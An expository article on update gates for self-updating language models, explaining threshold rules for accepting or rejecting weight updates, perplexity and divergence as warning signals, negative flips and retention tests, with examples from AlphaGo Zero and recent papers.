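# Automatic acceptance and rejection of model updates by metric thresholds

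## What an update gate does

An update gate is a rule for deciding, from measured scores, whether a newly trained version of a machine-learning model replaces the version now in use. Operators need one when a model keeps learning after its first training, because each round of learning produces another version, and some versions are worse than the one they would replace. The rule can be a single line of code, and nearly all the difficulty is in producing the scores it uses.

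### How a language model's weights change after training

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It stores what it learned in training in its weights, the billions of numbers that turn an input into a prediction. The developer sets the weights during a long training period and usually leaves them unchanged afterward. For this reason, *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes deployed models as largely static, with knowledge that stops at a cutoff date and no memory of what a user adds in conversation once the session ends.

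An operator can make new knowledge last by storing it outside the model and pasting it into the input when it seems relevant, or by writing it into the weights. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for doing both at different speeds. In their design, an external memory stores new experience quickly, and occasional training rounds distil the accumulated memory into the core model. The weights change only in these rounds because frequent updates cause forgetting, unstable training and a declining ability to learn. A gate on such a system would have few updates to accept or reject, each of them large.

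One round of writing recent data or experience into the weights is a consolidation step. There are four main kinds:

- Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the new data and may move any of the weights.
- A low-rank adapter leaves a weight matrix W untouched, trains two thin matrices B and A, and adds their product, giving W + BA. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, that means about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.
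- Distillation trains the model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher, which may be another model or the same model with the new material in its input. Behrouz and colleagues use a variant in which a smaller version of a network teaches a larger one.
- Direct weight editing skips the training run and solves an equation for the weight change that makes the model give a chosen answer to a chosen prompt.

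A gate can treat all four kinds of update alike, since each takes one set of weights and returns another. They differ in how easily an operator can undo them. An adapter is easy to remove because it stays in a separate file until someone merges it into the model. Fine-tuning overwrites the old weights, so the operator needs a saved copy to restore them.

### Why a step that teaches can also damage

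No weight encodes only one fact. The weights that encode a new product specification are also used for arithmetic, French grammar and declining dangerous requests. Training on new data changes the weights to reduce the error on that data, and nothing in the process protects abilities that the data doesn't exercise. The resulting loss of abilities is usually called catastrophic forgetting.

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports how much a model can forget over successive updates. The researchers wrote six batches of 500 facts, in sequence, into a small open model with 1.7 billion weights. After the five later updates, the model kept 19.3% of its initial recall of the first batch. When half of each update's training material came from earlier batches, the figure rose to 84.8%. Replaying earlier material in this way is the standard remedy, but it covers only what the operator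 thinks to include.

The same mechanism can weaken safe behaviour. A refusal is a learned pattern in the weights like any other. A batch of new facts normally contains no dangerous requests, so if the pattern weakens, the training error does not rise and the run looks successful to the operator.

A successful run also doesn't guarantee that the model learned the new material. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues wrote eight Python libraries into a model, one at a time. Accuracy rose by about 10.7 points on the libraries where it had started below 28%, but by only 2.7 points on the library where it had started highest, at 31.1%. The training error fell normally there too. To know what a consolidation step did, an operator has to test the resulting model separately for both gains and damage.

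### The loop and the decision rule

Call the weights now in use at round *t* the incumbent, $\theta_t$, and the new data $D_t$. The operator saves a copy of the incumbent and runs the consolidation step $U$, which yields a candidate:

$$\theta'_t = U(\theta_t, D_t).$$

Both versions then take the same tests. Let $s_0$ be the score on the new material and $s_1, \dots, s_K$ the scores on everything the update should leave intact, with signs arranged so that higher is better (perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, enters with a minus sign). The gate works on the differences

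$$d_k = s_k(\theta'_t) - s_k(\theta_t)$$

and applies a rule of this form:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \theta'_t & \text{if } d_0 \ge g \ \text{ and } \ d_k \ge -m_k \ \text{ for every } k = 1, \dots, K,\\ \theta_t & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $g$ is the smallest gain that justifies an update, and the margin $m_k$ is the largest drop in the score on test *k* that the gate tolerates. An accepted candidate becomes the new incumbent. If the gate rejects the candidate, the operator restores the saved copy, which undoes the round's changes to the weights.

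The formula requires a model to pass every test, so failing one is enough for rejection, whereas a gate that averages the scores lets a gain on one test offset a loss on another. The formula also compares each update with the latest incumbent, so small losses within the margin can add up over many rounds and leave the model far below where it started. Detecting this drift requires keeping a fixed early version in the comparison.

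### Four outcomes

The scores are estimates. A test has a few hundred items, and another few hundred of the same kind would give a slightly different number. So the gate sees $d_k$, while what matters is the true difference, the one an endless test would show. Setting the gate's decision against the truth gives four cases:

| | Candidate truly meets the conditions | Candidate truly fails them |
|---|---|---|
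| Gate accepts | correct acceptance | false acceptance |
| Gate rejects | false rejection | correct rejection |

A false acceptance replaces the incumbent with a worse model, which then serves users and becomes the starting point for the next candidate. A false rejection wastes a training run and leaves the model without knowledge it could have gained. False rejections are also harder to discover afterwards, because nobody keeps using the rejected version.

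A gate can avoid all false rejections by accepting every update, or all false acceptances by rejecting every update, which is effectively the policy for an ordinary static language model. Between these extremes, tightening the threshold on the same tests reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. To reduce both at once, the operator needs better measurements.

### AlphaGo Zero's gate, and AlphaZero without one

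DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Zero, used an early update gate with exact published numbers. The program learned by playing against itself, with the current best player generating games and a neural network training on them. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, saved a checkpoint of the network every 1,000 training steps and had it play 400 games against the best player so far. If the checkpoint won more than 55% of them, it became the best player, generated the training games, 25,000 per iteration, and served as the baseline for later checkpoints. Otherwise the previous best player stayed in place. The researchers chose the 55% threshold "to avoid selecting on noise alone".

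If the challenger is exactly as strong as the incumbent and the games are independent (a simplification, since both sides always chose the move their search favoured most), it wins an average of 200 of the 400 games, with a standard deviation of 10. A 50% gate would pass such a challenger nearly half the time. A 55% gate requires 221 wins, which it would reach in about 2% of matches. A challenger that truly wins only 45% of its games would almost never pass the 55% gate.

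The table also shows that the gate often rejects small improvements. A challenger with a true win rate of 52% is better than the incumbent but passes only about one time in nine, while one with a true win rate of 60% passes about 98% of the time. Rejecting small improvements did little harm in AlphaGo Zero because training continued from the rejected weights and produced another checkpoint to test a thousand steps later. A rejection only meant that the old player kept generating the games. A gate on a deployed language model discards more than that if it restores the incumbent.

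Two months later DeepMind dropped the check. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes AlphaZero, which keeps one continually updated network and always generates games with the latest weights. In a 100-game Go match, AlphaZero beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, 60 to 40.

The match shows that a self-play loop can reach a very high standard without a gate. It does not show that the gate had been useless, because AlphaZero made other changes too. It stopped exploiting the symmetries of the Go board and stopped tuning its search settings for each game. It also trained on batches twice as large and on 21 million games, against 4.9 million for its opponent. No experiment in the paper switches only the gate on or off.

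The reasons are fairly easy to infer, though the paper does not test them. Saving computation was probably the smaller one. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run had 700,000 training steps and so about 700 checkpoints. Testing each one with 400 games would take about 280,000 games, less than 6% of the number played for training. Delay may have mattered more, because after every rejection an older player keeps producing the data. The gate also had little to catch. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report that learning progressed smoothly, without the oscillations or forgetting that earlier work had led people to expect, although the gate was in place at the time. A slightly weak network does limited harm in such a loop. It plays some poor games, but the final scores expose its mistakes and the next training steps correct them.

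A language model in public use has almost none of these protections. A bad version answers users instead of generating practice games. No final score shows which answers were wrong, and the next batch of data may be unrelated to the ability that the last one broke. Go also has one measure of success, which the gate tested directly, while a general model has thousands of uses and any test suite samples only a few. The case for a gate gets stronger as bad updates become more harmful and less likely to correct themselves, but the updates also get harder to measure.

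### Where self-updating language models stand

Research on language models that update their own weights often includes the parts of an update gate without connecting them. *In-Cell Learning* is a clear example, partly because Liu and colleagues are open about the gap. They start from models released in 4-bit form, where each weight is stored as one of sixteen levels multiplied by a shared scale, so many exact values round to the same level. Their method moves each weight only within the range that rounds to its original level, and keeps the update in a separate file. Removing that file rolls the model back to the released version, bit for bit.

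They describe a cycle of five stages: write, saturate, validate, consolidate, rehearse. They call the validation stage the gate, and they use "consolidate" in the narrower sense of rounding the updated weights into a new 4-bit file to make room for more writing. In one run, they wrote six batches of facts in sequence into an 8-billion-weight model and scored it along the way on four standard multiple-choice tests. ARC-easy and ARC-challenge consist of school science questions, HellaSwag tests whether the model can pick the plausible continuation of a short passage, and WinoGrande tests whether it can identify what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. With 600 items per test, the standard error of a score is about 2 points.

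| Test | Released model | After first update | After sixth update |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-easy | 78.7 | 78.5 | 74.3 |
| ARC-challenge | 55.8 | 56.3 | 52.8 |
| HellaSwag | 67.7 | 59.5 | 54.0 |
| WinoGrande | 68.8 | 70.0 | 64.2 |

The first update lowered the HellaSwag score by 8.2 points, about four standard errors, and left the other three test scores unchanged. Yet Liu and colleagues write that the validation stage "still gates nothing". They did not use scores to accept or reject any update, and they rolled nothing back.

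A gate with a margin of 5 points on every test would have rejected the first update. With the same margin on the average of the four tests, it would have accepted the update, because the average fell by only 1.7 points. The update also taught the model to recall 76% of the new facts, so an operator might reasonably want to keep it despite the loss on HellaSwag. Someone has to decide beforehand how much the ability HellaSwag tests matters, because no statistical procedure can settle that. The required gain $g$ would have mattered too. By the sixth batch, the model recalled only 38% of the new facts straight after learning them, and a gate that checked only for damage would have kept accepting updates that taught less and less.

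As the loop's one strict check, Liu and colleagues verified after every update that all 6.9 billion weights covered by the guarantee still rounded to the released values. All six updates passed, including the one that lowered the HellaSwag score by 8.2 points. The check guarantees that the original can be recovered, but it does not measure the quality of the updated model. They also looked for an internal signal that took little compute and could tell an operator when to make a new 4-bit file. They tried the room left for further writing and the average distance the weights had moved, but neither worked as a trigger, so their runs used a fixed schedule.

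If Liu and colleagues had used the scores to accept or reject updates, they would still have missed small losses. In the 8-billion-weight run, making a new 4-bit file changed the four test scores by −1.3, −2.0, −1.5 and +1.3 points, each within one standard error, and an earlier draft of the paper concluded that the operation caused no measurable loss. They later pooled five such events from three runs at two model sizes and withdrew the claim, because the average score had fallen in all five, by a mean of 0.80 points with a standard error of 0.24. A gate with a 5-point margin on each test would have accepted all five.

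## Perplexity as a warning signal

Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts existing text, is an obvious first check for an update gate because it is quicker to compute and much less noisy than benchmark scores. A benchmark of 600 questions has an uncertainty of about two points, and running several of them after every consolidation step takes time. Perplexity shows within seconds that a model is badly damaged, but it can barely change when a model loses an ability or a safe habit.

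### What the number measures

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position it gives a probability to every token that could come next. For a reference text $x_1, \dots, x_N$, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, which is the quantity that training minimises. The loss is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. A perplexity of 8 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct next tokens was one in eight. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

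To compute perplexity, the model reads the text once and returns all the probabilities together, so it doesn't have to write anything and nobody has to grade an answer. Each token provides a measurement, so a modest text supplies 100,000 of them, compared with the benchmark's 600 right-or-wrong results. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) tracks forgetting in small models by their perplexity on C4, a large collection of web text, partly because perplexity is smoother and less noisy than accuracy.

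Perplexity depends on the average loss across all tokens, so a small increase can come from a large loss on a few of them. If an update raises perplexity from 8.00 to 8.08, the increase is 1%, or about 0.01 nats per token. Spread evenly, this makes every correct token 1% less likely, and no user will notice. But if the whole loss falls on 1% of the tokens, each of them loses about one nat, and the correct tokens there become about 2.7 times less likely. A token that used to have a probability of 50% now has 18%. If those tokens are the digits in arithmetic answers, the model has become much worse at arithmetic, although perplexity has risen by only 1%. In real updates, improvements on other tokens also offset some of the loss, so perplexity reflects even less of the damage.

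### Choices that change the reading

The same model can have very different perplexities on different texts. GPT-2 XL, an old open model with 1.5 billion weights, scores 17.8 on a set of Wikipedia articles in *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), but 68.39 on sentences from books, news and the web in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024). These sentences average 23 words and stand alone, so the model has little context to predict from, which probably explains most of the gap. The choice of text also determines which damage perplexity can reveal. Yang and colleagues kept only English sentences, so a model that had lost its ability to process French might still pass their check.

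Perplexity is computed from the average loss per token, so it depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A text with a total loss of 2,079 nats has a perplexity of 8.0 if it is cut into 1,000 tokens and 5.3 if it is cut into 1,250, even though the model predicts the whole text equally well in both cases. Few updates change the tokenizer, but an operator who adds tokens or compares models from different families should divide the total loss by the number of characters or bytes instead.

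Yang and colleagues treat any perplexity above 1,000 as a collapse. Their three unedited models start at about 68, 50 and 37, so perplexity must rise to roughly 15, 20 and 27 times its starting value to cross the threshold, and the best model can deteriorate the most before it is flagged. A relative threshold avoids this. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) compares edits at a limit of 1.15 times the unedited model's perplexity. This limit is tight if the damage is spread evenly across tokens, but if the damage were concentrated on 1% of them, a 15% rise would mean that the model had made the correct tokens there about a million times less likely.

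If a relative threshold compares each update only with the model it would replace, 70 updates that each pass a 1% limit can together double perplexity. Comparing updates with the original model reveals this cumulative increase, but the original is a poor baseline for passages whose facts the operator has since deliberately changed.

### An alarm for gross damage

The best evidence for perplexity as a warning signal comes from direct weight editing, which can severely damage a model. Yang and colleagues used ROME, a method that inserts one fact into a model by changing a single weight matrix. After they inserted the fact that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter into GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, it could no longer produce coherent text.

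To find out how common this was, the researchers wrote statements from CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements, into fresh copies of the model one at a time. Single ROME edits pushed perplexity above 1,000 in 77 cases for GPT-2 XL, 85 for GPT-J and 21 for Llama 2 7B. That is less than half a percent of the collection, which helps explain why earlier evaluations, based on samples and averages, had missed it. The full survey covered four editing methods, three models and two collections, and took about 43 days on one graphics processor. If every entry was run, that is about 383,000 edits, with under ten seconds each for the edit and the perplexity check. Running a benchmark suite after every edit would have been impractical.

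Yang and colleagues then checked whether perplexity tracked task performance. They made 23 damaged versions of each model, 20 with perplexities spread between the original value and 1,000, and three with perplexities near 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000. On every task, versions with higher perplexity tended to score worse, and the rank correlations were all statistically significant.

The researchers also made 107 edits in sequence to Llama 2 7B, once with ordinary facts and once with facts that had each wrecked at least one of the three models when edited alone. PIQA contains two-choice questions about everyday physics, LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and Natural Questions contains factual questions. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, spreads each change over several layers.

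| Llama 2 7B | Perplexity | PIQA (%) | LAMBADA (%) | Natural Questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 37.25 | 78.5 | 68.1 | 18.6 |
| ROME, ordinary facts | 37.5 | 78.0 | 67.3 | 17.3 |
| MEMIT, ordinary facts | 99.8 | 70.7 | 49.2 | 1.2 |
| Fine-tuning, ordinary facts | 2,170 | 57.6 | 0.02 | 0 |
| ROME, hard facts | 1.19 × 10¹¹ | 54.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random guessing | – | 50 | 0 | 0 |

An alarm is meant to catch models like those at the bottom of the table, which no gate should accept. Perplexity identifies them without any benchmark questions. The alarm missed the MEMIT model, which had lost nearly all its ability to answer factual questions, because its perplexity was a tenth of the alarm level. A limit of 1.15 times the original perplexity would have easily rejected this model, so the problem was the threshold rather than perplexity itself.

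A strong correlation over perplexities from 37 to about 50,000 is little evidence about the difference between 37.25 and 37.5, which is where most candidates from a careful update process will fall. Yang and colleagues likewise propose perplexity for monitoring drastic change, not for ranking models precisely.

Within that limit, perplexity did better than locality, a standard check on edits that tests whether the model still gives its old answers to a few unrelated questions. One edit to GPT-2 XL got a perfect locality score even though perplexity rose to 6,275 and PIQA accuracy fell to 54.6%, close to guessing. Another edit got a locality score of zero but left the model essentially intact.

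*Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (2025) relies on the 2024 correlation and uses perplexity on a 50-sentence version of the same text as a proxy for collapse. *One Mask to Rule Them All* again finds that ROME can severely damage models, with perplexity above one million in extreme cases, but the effect differs widely between models. After editing, perplexity rose from 17.8 to 44.5 for GPT-2 XL, from 7.43 to 8.07 for Qwen-2.5, and from 9.46 to 9.59 for LLaMA-3.2.

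Research on compression, which shrinks a model to save memory, tests the link between perplexity and accuracy more closely. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) finds that perplexity tracks accuracy on tests of fluency but not on tests of reasoning, so it is a reliable substitute for accuracy only on some benchmarks. Compression differs from learning, but the result is consistent with perplexity being an average over all tokens, since predicting most tokens in ordinary text requires fluency and predicting only a few requires a chain of reasoning.

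### Damage that perplexity misses

*Sleep-Wake Memory Convergence in Weight-Edited Language Models* (February 2026), a preprint by the independent researcher Baranov that has not been peer reviewed, appears to give a clear example of the problem inside a consolidation loop. It describes a system that writes facts into a model with MEMIT and later runs "sleep" cycles to repair them. On a model with 8 billion weights, recall was 0.92 after 13 edits and 0.57 after 14. Those figures match 12 facts out of 13 and 8 out of 14, so the last edit seems to have made the model unable to recall several earlier facts. The reported rise in perplexity "at 14 facts" is 0.5%.

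The abstract doesn't show that perplexity stayed flat while recall collapsed. Its recall figures are for edits made without any protection, while its perplexity figure is for the sleep cycles, in which constrained edits restore the lost facts. Both involve 14 facts, but the model may have been in a very different state in each case. I guess that perplexity would still have stayed flat during the collapse, because a general reference text is unlikely to mention any of the 14 facts.

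Tests of safe behaviour provide stronger evidence. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) compressed the cache, where a model keeps intermediate results for the text it has already read, without changing the weights. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B's perplexity rose by 3%, and the model complied with 15.2% of the harmful requests it had previously refused. With a 3-bit cache, LLaMA-3.1's perplexity rose to 31.0, but the model complied with only 1.7% of the requests it had previously refused. Qwen-2.5-7B failed on both measures. Xu and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the fact that refusals depend on a few directions in the model's internal state, while perplexity reflects all of them.

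Whether a 3% rise counts as "flat" depends on the gate's limit. The Mistral configuration would have failed a 1% limit but passed a 15% one. Tightening the limit would not solve the problem, because the LLaMA result gives no evidence that a given rise in perplexity corresponds to a given loss of refusals.

Choosing low-perplexity answers doesn't reliably restore safety either. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) studies watermarks, which alter a model's word choices so that software can later recognise its text. Picking the lowest-perplexity answer from several candidates did not consistently reduce unsafe answers. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) uses perplexity to judge how natural safety-training examples look to the base model. Models tend to retain safe behaviour better when the examples look more natural, but the correlation is only 0.28, which accounts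 for about 8% of the variation. The paper recommends the measure as a low-compute screen, not as a replacement for safety tests.

Even a direct test of a model's answers can miss some lost abilities. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026), a model given a thousand edits through a cautiously tuned adapter answered multiple-choice questions as well as before but was substantially worse at judging which retrieved document to believe.

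### Divergence and entropy

Perplexity uses only the probability of the token that actually comes next. Divergence from a reference model uses the whole list of probabilities. If $p$ is the incumbent's distribution over the next token and $q$ the candidate's, the Kullback–Leibler divergence at that position is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The gate averages it over a text.

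Measuring the divergence between the two models' output distributions detects changes that cancel out in perplexity. Suppose the candidate multiplies the correct token's probability by 1.1 at half the positions and divides it by 1.1 at the other half. Perplexity doesn't change, but the divergence is positive. Yang and colleagues note that Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues proposed measuring the side effects of edits this way in 2023, because checking only the model's answers misses shifts in the underlying probabilities. This takes more resources than perplexity because the operator needs full distributions from both models, often with more than 100,000 entries per token.

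Averaging dilutes divergence too, so a change of one nat at 1% of positions adds only 0.01 nats to the mean. A candidate also diverges from the incumbent whether it has corrected an error or acquired one. A gate can therefore use divergence to flag unexpected change on text unrelated to the update, but it needs another test to decide whether the change is bad.

Measuring the unedited model's perplexity on text written by the edited model is related to measuring divergence but takes less computation. *HeadEdit* (2026), which corrects behaviour by adjusting a model's first output token, measures perplexity on everything after that token and reports values below 2.51 across four models and three behaviours. The original models therefore still assigned high probability to the edited models' text. Perplexity is a useful check on fluency, but a false answer can be as fluent as a true one. In one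 of the paper's examples, an unedited model correctly answers "Afghanistan" and then switches to "Russia" when the user objects.

Output entropy needs no second model and no correct next token:

$$H(q) = -\sum_v q(v)\log q(v).$$

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability. A sharp rise can mean that an update has left the model unusually uncertain, and a sharp fall can mean that it has started to repeat a stock phrase. But entropy is low whenever the model is confident, whether it is right or wrong. A related measure, the variety of word sequences in generated text, did poorly in Yang and colleagues' comparison, where the collapsed GPT-2 XL scored 612, only 5% below the intact model's 643.

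### Adjusting replay instead of rejecting the update

A training system can respond to a rise in perplexity without rejecting the update. In *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns*, Khadangi (2026) uses the rise during training to decide how much old data to replay. Khadangi tests a new model design in versions with 149 to 560 million weights, training them on web text, then Wikipedia, then school mathematics problems.

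When the model finishes task $k$, the system records its perplexity on that task, $P_k^{\text{post}}$. Later it computes the average forgetting over the tasks already finished:

$$\bar f(t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal K|}\sum_{k\in\mathcal K}\max\bigl(0,\ \log P_k(t) - \log P_k^{\text{post}}\bigr).$$

Logarithms make the signal relative, so a 10% rise counts the same whether perplexity started at 20 or 200. The maximum with zero prevents improvement on one task from cancelling forgetting on another. Because $P_k^{\text{post}}$ stays fixed, slow drift accumulates in the signal, whereas a moving baseline would hide it. All three features would also suit a gate that accepts or rejects updates.

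Every 240 training steps, the controller estimates these perplexities from five training batches per task, divides $\bar f$ by the logarithm of a reference perplexity (or by 1 if the logarithm is smaller), and smooths the result. If the smoothed value exceeds a target of 0.001, the controller raises the weight on replayed data above its base of 0.05, up to a maximum of 0.15. It raises the weight further if the excess persists from one check to the next. It also adjusts the size of the replay batches and the share of older material in them.

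If perplexity on one old task rises 10% from a reference of 20, the forgetting is 0.095 nats, or 0.032 after dividing by the reference loss. Smoothing from an initial value of zero reduces this to 0.022, which raises the replay weight from 0.05 to about 0.07. This small increase comes while training can still correct the forgetting.

It was not enough to preserve the first task. In the 226-million-weight version, perplexity on web text rose from 38 when that stage ended to 990 at the end of the run, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 22 to 69. By then the replay weight had almost certainly reached its ceiling. Without the memory module, which includes the replay system, the final figures were 2,016 and 613, so the module as a whole helped. Khadangi also reports much less forgetting over the run than in ordinary Transformers, the standard design for language models, with an average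 of 0.44 nats against 1.15 to 1.30.

The controller can only respond by increasing replay, and once the weight reaches 0.15 it cannot respond more strongly. An operator who wanted to keep the web-text ability would also need a gate that stops training and restores the saved weights when $\bar f$ reaches a set limit.

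## Testing for lost capabilities

An operator needs tests with known answers to find out which abilities an update has damaged, including those whose loss barely changes perplexity. The tests must show whether the model learned what the update was meant to teach, whether it retained what earlier updates taught it, and whether it kept its general ability.

### What a capability check asks

To check whether the update worked, the operator tests the candidate on questions about the new material that were not used in training. The questions should also require the model to use what it learned, because a model can repeat a fact without being able to reason from it. *Cortex* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for writing the effect of a document or instruction into a model's weights. After one of the method's two versions made 50 factual edits to a 14-billion-weight model, the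 model correctly answered 95.6% of direct questions about the new facts, but only 30.7% of questions that needed a further inference.

A retention suite tests whether the model still knows what it learned from earlier updates. The operator adds questions after each accepted update, and removes or corrects them when a later update deliberately replaces a fact. Otherwise the gate would penalise the model for learning the replacement. The suite is necessary even when an update leaves all earlier weights unchanged, because the new weights change the computation that the earlier ones are part of. Zhang, He and colleagues froze the weights from previous edits and trained only new ones. Without practice on old questions, accuracy on the first 25 facts fell to 40.5% in one version and 8.0% in the other after 25 more edits. With practice, it stayed above 96% in both.

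An anchor suite is a fixed set of general tests on subjects such as school mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Because the questions never change, the operator can compare the tenth candidate directly with the original model.

A good result on one set of tests implies little about the others. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, both versions of Cortex let the open model GPT-OSS-20B keep roughly all the benefit of written advice after it was removed. But one version preserved 95% of the model's score on general knowledge and mathematics, while the other preserved 23%. On programming tasks, two competing methods preserved 98 to 101% of the model's other abilities but captured at most 11% of the benefit of the documentation, and in the worst case the model did slightly worse than before.

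### A release gate with four checks

Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, specifies a release gate in unusual detail. It belongs to a software system that trains adapters on a model's own verified work, although the paper's main experiments used a simpler gate. A candidate must pass all four checks:

| Check | Tests | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement | Tasks of the kind the update should improve | A one-sided exact paired sign test is significant at 0.05, and the candidate solves at least as many tasks as the incumbent |
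| Retention | The held-out suite of every earlier release | Accuracy drops by at most 0.05 on each suite |
| Anchor | A frozen suite of general tasks | Accuracy drops by at most 0.02 |
| Serving | Up to eight held-out tasks, answered again through the real server | The server reports the candidate's digital fingerprint, and at least 75% of its answers agree with those from the test |

The sign test counts only the tasks that one model solves and the other fails. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any of these tasks. Five wins and no losses would then happen by chance one time in 32, which passes at the 0.05 level. Four wins and no losses would happen one time in 16, which does not pass. Related tasks count as one, so a candidate can't pass by solving five near-copies of the same problem. The gate also drops any question that matches one of the candidate's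 training prompts.

The serving check guards against testing one model and deploying another. The fingerprint catches the wrong file, and the repeated answers can catch an adapter that the server loads but applies incorrectly. With only eight answers, though, a server with a fault that changed a fifth of all answers would still pass the check about 80% of the time.

A check without a measured result counts as failed. Otherwise, a crashed grader or a missing test suite would look the same as a model that had lost no capabilities. For the same reason, if a software fault ruins an attempt at an improvement task, the attempt counts as unsolved. Schröder reports one gap in the rule. The gate skips an additional set of reserved "canary" tasks if the set is empty, and an earlier version of the software supplied no canary tasks for some releases.

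Schröder also points out that the limits can rule out any net loss on small suites. On an anchor suite of 40 questions, a net loss of one answer lowers accuracy by 0.025, which exceeds a margin of 0.02. The software now has a 200-question suite, on which the same margin allows a net loss of four answers, and an option to set the limit as a number of answers. A retention suite with fewer than 20 questions has the same problem at a margin of 0.05.

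A more basic flaw in the retention check is that its questions come from the part of each dataset that the operator kept out of training. This is sensible for a skill such as repairing code, because unseen problems test whether the skill survived. But for separate facts, the questions cover material the release never taught, so a model could forget everything it learned and still pass. Schröder's remedy, not yet implemented, is to build the check from what the model demonstrably learned in each release.

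### Broken answers behind a higher score

The retention and anchor limits apply to total accuracy, so gains on some questions can pay for losses on others. Suppose an incumbent and a candidate take the same 100-question test:

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent right | 64 | 6 |
| Incumbent wrong | 8 | 22 |

The score rises from 70 to 72 because the candidate gains eight correct answers and loses six. The totals alone don't distinguish it from a candidate that gains two and loses none. Schröder's improvement check would reject the first candidate, because an equally good model would win at least 8 of the 14 questions that only one of the two models answers correctly about 40% of the time. But the check requires evidence of a net gain and does not limit losses, so 60 gains and 40 losses on a larger test would pass. The retention check would accept 15 gains and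 20 losses on 100 questions.

An answer that changes from right to wrong is a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), by Yan, Xiong and colleagues, introduced the measure for image classifiers. The negative flip rate is the share of all test items that flip:

$$\mathrm{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{old model right on } i \text{ and new model wrong on } i\bigr].$$

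The change in accuracy is the rate of positive flips minus the rate of negative flips, here 8% − 6% = 2%. Xie and colleagues brought the measure to language processing in 2021. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), researchers now use it to study new versions of language models and the effects of training on human preferences.

Published flip rates are not always comparable, because their denominators differ. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide the number of flips by the number of items the old model got right, which gives 6 out of 70, or 8.6%, in the example. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) adds a measure called negative flip impact, the share of the new model's errors that are flips. In the example, 6 of the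 candidate's 28 errors, or 21%, would not have occurred without the update.

Flips deserve separate attention because people and software come to depend on answers that work, and correcting one user's query doesn't help another user whose query has stopped working. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) warns that just a few flips can disrupt later processing steps even when average performance has improved.

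Sheng and Lu found many flips in five updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each update was within a model family and raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points. For each update, they analysed 43 to 125 problems that the old model had solved from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The new model failed 10 to 17 of them. On a general-knowledge test, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor, Qwen3, chose the howler monkey.

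*MUSCLE* (2024) reports that small overall gains tend to come with more flips. On one multiple-choice test, moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy by only 0.17 points, and the negative flip rate was 10.3%. An extra adapter trained to reduce flips lowered the rate by 41% there, but slightly raised it for another pair of models. Consolidation steps also usually bring small gains, but they start from the incumbent's weights, so they probably flip fewer answers than a separately trained release.

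Some flips are random. In Schröder's experiments, the last round of training lost 14 to 30% of the previous version's correct answers, even though the total number of correct answers rose. But retraining on identical data with a different random seed also changed many individual answers, while average accuracy stayed about the same. On an exam of 2,340 questions, one such pair of models disagreed on 144, with one model right on 87 of them and the other on 57. A gate that allowed no flips would therefore reject even a rerun of the incumbent's training. An operator can use such a rerun to estimate the background rate of flips, then judge a candidate by how far it exceeds that rate.

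An operator can't reliably find flips without an answer key. Sheng and Lu tried to predict them from the models' confidence, the divergence between the two models' probabilities, and other signals. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, ranking questions by the new model's confidence put a flip above an unbroken answer 82 to 85% of the time, but only when the researchers already knew which questions the old model had got right. Across all questions, the figure fell to 59 to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. No signal was best for every task and update.

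### One retention score for unlike tests

A single retention score can hide a loss on one test, as the average of four tests did with the HellaSwag drop in *In-Cell Learning*. Zhang, He and colleagues define a retention rate as

$$\mathrm{RR} = \frac{\text{updated model's score on what should not change}}{\text{original model's score on what should not change}}.$$

The main reported result is a retention rate of 99.8% after 50 edits to the 14-billion-weight model. The tests used to measure retention vary by task. For a long series of edits, they include questions about nearby facts, general knowledge, obscure facts and school mathematics. For a single edit, they cover only nearby facts. For a new persona, retention is measured by the fluency of the model's writing, so a score of 99% doesn't show that the model kept its mathematical ability.

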